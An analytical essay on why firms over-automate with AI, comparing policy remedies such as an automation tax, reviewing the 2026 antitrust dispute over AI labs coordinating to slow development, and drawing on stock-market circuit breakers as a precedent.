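In the earlier example based on Falk and Tsoukalas's model, each of ten firms automates 66.5 per cent of its jobs, although all would earn more if each automated only 35 per cent. Suppose they promise to cut back to 35 per cent. If all ten keep the promise, each earns 0.061 of a wage per job. A firm that secretly goes back to 66.5 per cent while the others stay at 35 earns 0.111, so every firm has a reason to cheat. Falk and Tsoukalas conclude that no voluntary agreement of this kind enforces itself. They add that each firm's share of the harm is too small to motivate a negotiation, that rivals cannot observe how much a firm has automated, and that nobody can undo a cheating rival's investment.

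An agreement among only some of the firms achieves less. If five of the ten act as one, they bear half of the lost demand between them and cut automation to 52.5 per cent. Each member earns 0.010 more than with no agreement, while each outsider earns 0.025 more and gives up nothing. The paper does not work out the largest group that can last, but its profit equation gives the answer. In units of $\ell^2/(N^2k)$, belonging to a group of $M$ firms is worth $(M-1)^2/2$ to each member, and leaving it is worth $(M-1)(M-2)$ if the remaining members adjust their target and keep cooperating. Leaving is therefore worth more than staying in any group larger than three, however many firms the industry has. In an industry of ten, a group of three would lower total automation by about 2 points.

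The prospects are better if one breach ends the agreement. A cheating firm then gains about 0.05 of a wage per job each year until the others notice, and loses about 0.05 each year after that, when all the firms return to 66.5 per cent. At an interest rate of 10 per cent, keeping the agreement is more profitable than cheating if the others would notice a breach within about seven years. Falk and Tsoukalas, whose basic model covers a single period, may therefore be too pessimistic about a handful of large firms that let the same inspector examine their books. Their pessimism seems right for thousands of small insurers or restaurants, which could not monitor each other.

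### Why most policies leave the gap open

*The AI Layoff Trap* tests whether several policies would close the gap between how much firms automate and how much would be best for them as a group. The table shows the paper's formulas applied to the ten firms.

| Policy | Each firm automates | Joint optimum | Gap in points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 66.5% | 35% | 31.5 |
| Basic income | 66.5% | 35% | 31.5 |
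| Tax on profits | 66.5% | 35% | 31.5 |
| Firms share half their profits with workers | 65.5% | 35% | 30.5 |
| Retraining, so that replaced workers recover 60% of lost income instead of 30% | 68% | 50% | 18 |
| Tax of 0.315 of a wage on each automated job | 35% | 35% | 0 |

A basic income adds the same amount to spending no matter what a firm does, so automating one more job is as profitable as before. The income could even widen the gap, because higher sales attract new firms and each firm then bears a smaller part of the harm. A tax on profits also fails to change a firm's best choice, because a firm that pays a quarter of its profits in tax keeps three quarters of every saving and bears three quarters of every loss.

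Retraining narrows the gap between how much the firms automate and the joint optimum, but mostly by making automation less harmful. The joint optimum rises to 50 per cent and the firms automate slightly more than before, so the policy returns no work to people.

A tax on each automated job changes what the firm saves by automating it. With a tax of $\tau$ per job, a firm automates

$$\alpha = \frac{s - \tau - \ell/N}{k}$$

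The firm already bears $\ell/N$ of the lost demand. If the tax equals the rest, $\ell(1-1/N)$, the firm takes the whole loss into account and automates only up to the joint optimum. In the example, the tax is 0.315 of a wage, or £12,600 for each automated job at a wage of £40,000. No firm has to trust its rivals, and the tax office can demand payroll and purchasing records that rivals cannot see.

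Firms might still oppose the tax. In the example, each firm earns 0.012 of a wage per job more in the trap than if nobody automated, but 0.049 less after paying the tax. If the government returned the revenue to firms in equal shares, each would earn 0.061 more than if nobody automated, and so would gain from the tax. But Falk and Tsoukalas would rather spend the money on replaced workers. If workers received it as a flat payment and spent half in the industry, each firm would earn about 0.006 more than if nobody automated, slightly less than in the trap.

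The tax is also much better at preventing automation than at reversing it. A firm that cannot recover its integration costs keeps its AI until the tax reaches about 0.67 of a wage per job, the same threshold as for errors in the earlier example. This is more than twice the rate that would have stopped the firm at 35 per cent, before counting the cost of hiring and retraining. Even acting together, the ten firms would not want to restore the jobs, since each one would cost them 0.70 in savings and bring back only 0.35 in sales. A moderate tax might work later, when firms have to replace their systems and pay for integration again.

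### Objections to an automation tax

One objection Falk and Tsoukalas raise themselves is that a country that acts alone in taxing automation may drive it offshore. They suggest that countries act together or adjust for the tax at the border, as some do with carbon. Customs officials can calculate a border charge on steel from its tonnage and the fuel used to make it, but they would struggle to find out which parts of a foreign consultant's report a person wrote.

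Measuring automation inside a country is hard too. If a model drafts a claims decision and an assessor signs it after ten seconds, a tax inspector has to decide whether AI did that job. Falk and Tsoukalas argue that a rough tax is still worthwhile, because the loss grows with the square of the gap between the tax and the correct rate, so a tax at half the correct rate would remove three quarters of the loss. They concede that their comparison leaves out administrative costs, distortions elsewhere in the labour market and political feasibility.

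More fundamentally, the tax may not be justified, because its correct rate depends on how much income replaced workers lose. The rate is zero if they find equally good jobs, and the tax becomes a subsidy if they find better ones. Past technological changes often raised wages eventually, but workers who lost their jobs suffered large and lasting losses. Bonney and colleagues found that few US firms using AI had cut jobs, so the correct tax may be small for now.

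The tax also doesn't depend on how good the decisions are. An insurer whose model refuses valid claims would owe the same as one whose model works well. A rule requiring people to make a particular kind of decision is a more direct way to return it to them.

### Antitrust law and the proposal to slow AI

To a competition lawyer, firms that agree to hold back so they can raise their joint profits look much like a cartel. The leading AI companies faced this problem in September 2026, when they discussed slowing AI development. None of them proposed returning decisions to people, but the legal question would be similar if insurers agreed to withdraw their claims models.

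Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, started the public discussion on 12 September. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued that AI had begun to improve drastically faster because it was helping to build itself, and that companies needed time to make their systems safe. In the first step of his plan, a company gives outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees. A company can do this alone, and Anthropic committed to it at once. In the second step, companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. This needs government support because some forms of it are legally difficult. The last step is coordination between governments, including authoritarian ones.

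The evaluators matter for the same reason as the inspector in the ten-firm example. Lawfare quotes a leading AI company as saying it would expect to slow down or pause if its closest rivals did so "in a verifiable manner".

Amodei asked the US government for a narrow waiver for certain conversations about safety. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, welcomed the idea of federal safety requirements but said that companies need not wait for a waiver or a new law to begin. Three days after the essay, Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026) reported that the companies had already begun.

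On 18 September, four people who pay for AI subscriptions sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI in a federal court in California. Huamani (2026) reports in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* that much of their evidence for an unlawful agreement is the public replies that the heads of the other companies posted on the same day as Amodei's essay. They argue that slower progress makes their subscriptions worth less. They object only to the alleged private agreement between the companies, and not to a company slowing down by itself or to the companies asking for regulation or even an exemption.

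The complaint also cites a statement, signed in July, in which senior employees of several AI companies acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development. The companies' defenders could quote the same words to argue that an agreement is necessary.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked antitrust experts how the law should treat rivals who agree that safety requires slowing or coordinating the release of new capabilities. Most opposed a formal exemption but thought guidance from the agencies would help. The Chamber, a business lobby, printed selected answers without names or numbers, so they are better evidence of the range of opinions than of how common each one was. Several experts recommended business review letters, in which the Justice Department tells companies whether it would challenge a planned arrangement. One noted that industries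 have long set anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another opposed an exemption and wanted regulation in advance instead, arguing that the major developers had shown they don't act on safety concerns.

One expert pointed to the Supreme Court's 1978 decision in *National Society of Professional Engineers*. The engineers' society had barred its members from competing on price, arguing that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The Court refused to weigh safety against competition. If courts apply that reasoning to AI, a sincere concern for safety would not make an agreement to slow down legal. Joint testing and shared research carry less legal risk, and the lawyer Evan Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, thinks existing law leaves more room for them than the debate over an antitrust waiver suggests.

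Guidance would not have prevented the September lawsuit, because an agency's letter describes the agency's own intentions and does not bind private plaintiffs. Only a statute can protect the companies from such suits, and the politics are unfavourable. Some senators tried to add an antitrust exemption to the annual defence bill (Gold, 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*). But Senator Josh Hawley said there was "no world" in which he would agree to one, and the Trump administration called the companies' request "moat-digging", an attempt to keep competitors out (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request a ruse. An American exemption would also leave European competition law unchanged, as Constantin (2026) points out in *Sam Altman backs Dario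 Amodei's call to slow down*.

### Trading halts after the flash crash

In US share trading, which is heavily automated, a binding rule has already covered every rival. In the flash crash of 6 May 2010, US share prices collapsed and largely recovered within about 36 minutes. The Dow Jones index was down about 9 per cent at its lowest point. Exchanges had had market-wide trading halts since 1988, but only a fall of at least 10 per cent could trigger one, so the crash did not halt trading across the market.

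According to the Securities and Exchange Commission's *New Measures to Address Market Volatility*, the regulator approved a pilot scheme in June 2010 that paused trading in a single share after a sudden price move. On 31 May 2012 the regulator tightened the market-wide halts and replaced the pilot with Limit Up-Limit Down, which blocks trades outside a band around a share's price over the previous five minutes. WatersTechnology's *SEC Modifies 'Flash Crash' Circuit Breaker Rules* puts the band at 5 per cent for the most heavily traded shares and 10 per cent for most others, and double that at the opening and close.

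Both kinds of halt are still in force, according to the regulator's investor guide, *Stock Market Circuit Breakers*. Before 3:25 p.m., a fall in the S&P 500 index of 7 or 13 per cent from the previous day's close stops all trading for 15 minutes. A fall of 20 per cent stops it for the rest of the day. Moomoo's *What is Circuit Breakers?*, a stockbroker's explainer, lists five market-wide halts, one in 1997 under the old thresholds and four in March 2020.

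A firm that stops its trading software alone during a crash may lose money to firms that keep trading. A market-wide halt removes that worry because it stops everyone's trading across exchanges at once, so traders cannot move their orders to another exchange.

The halts limit automated trading but do not permanently return any decisions to people. They apply to human traders as well, and the software starts again after 15 minutes. People get time to think, and perhaps to switch off a faulty program. The halts have not always worked. On 24 August 2015, another sudden fall disrupted trading in exchange-traded funds, and Markets Media blames this partly on the breakdown of mechanisms meant to prevent volatility.

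Few industries could copy the stock market's trading pauses exactly. All share trading in the United States runs through venues that one regulator supervises, and a pause delays every firm by a few minutes. Insurers have no common exchange that could stop their claims models, but their regulators could make human assessment of contested claims a condition of the licence. Every insurer would then bear the cost at the same time, and a foreign competitor would need the same licence to sell in that country.

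A law requiring rivals to withdraw AI together would keep decisions with people until a vote changed it, much as emergency statutes keep powers with governments. Law entrenches emergency powers, but it is also the most dependable way to end AI delegation across rivals, because it can bind firms that would otherwise gain by continuing to use AI while others stopped. Passing such a law is hard because decisions stay with AI as long as legislators do nothing. The 2010 flash crash made action easier by alarming everyone at once. The SEC approved pilot trading halts within weeks, and the halts that replaced them have outlasted the crisis by more than a decade, as emergency measures often do.
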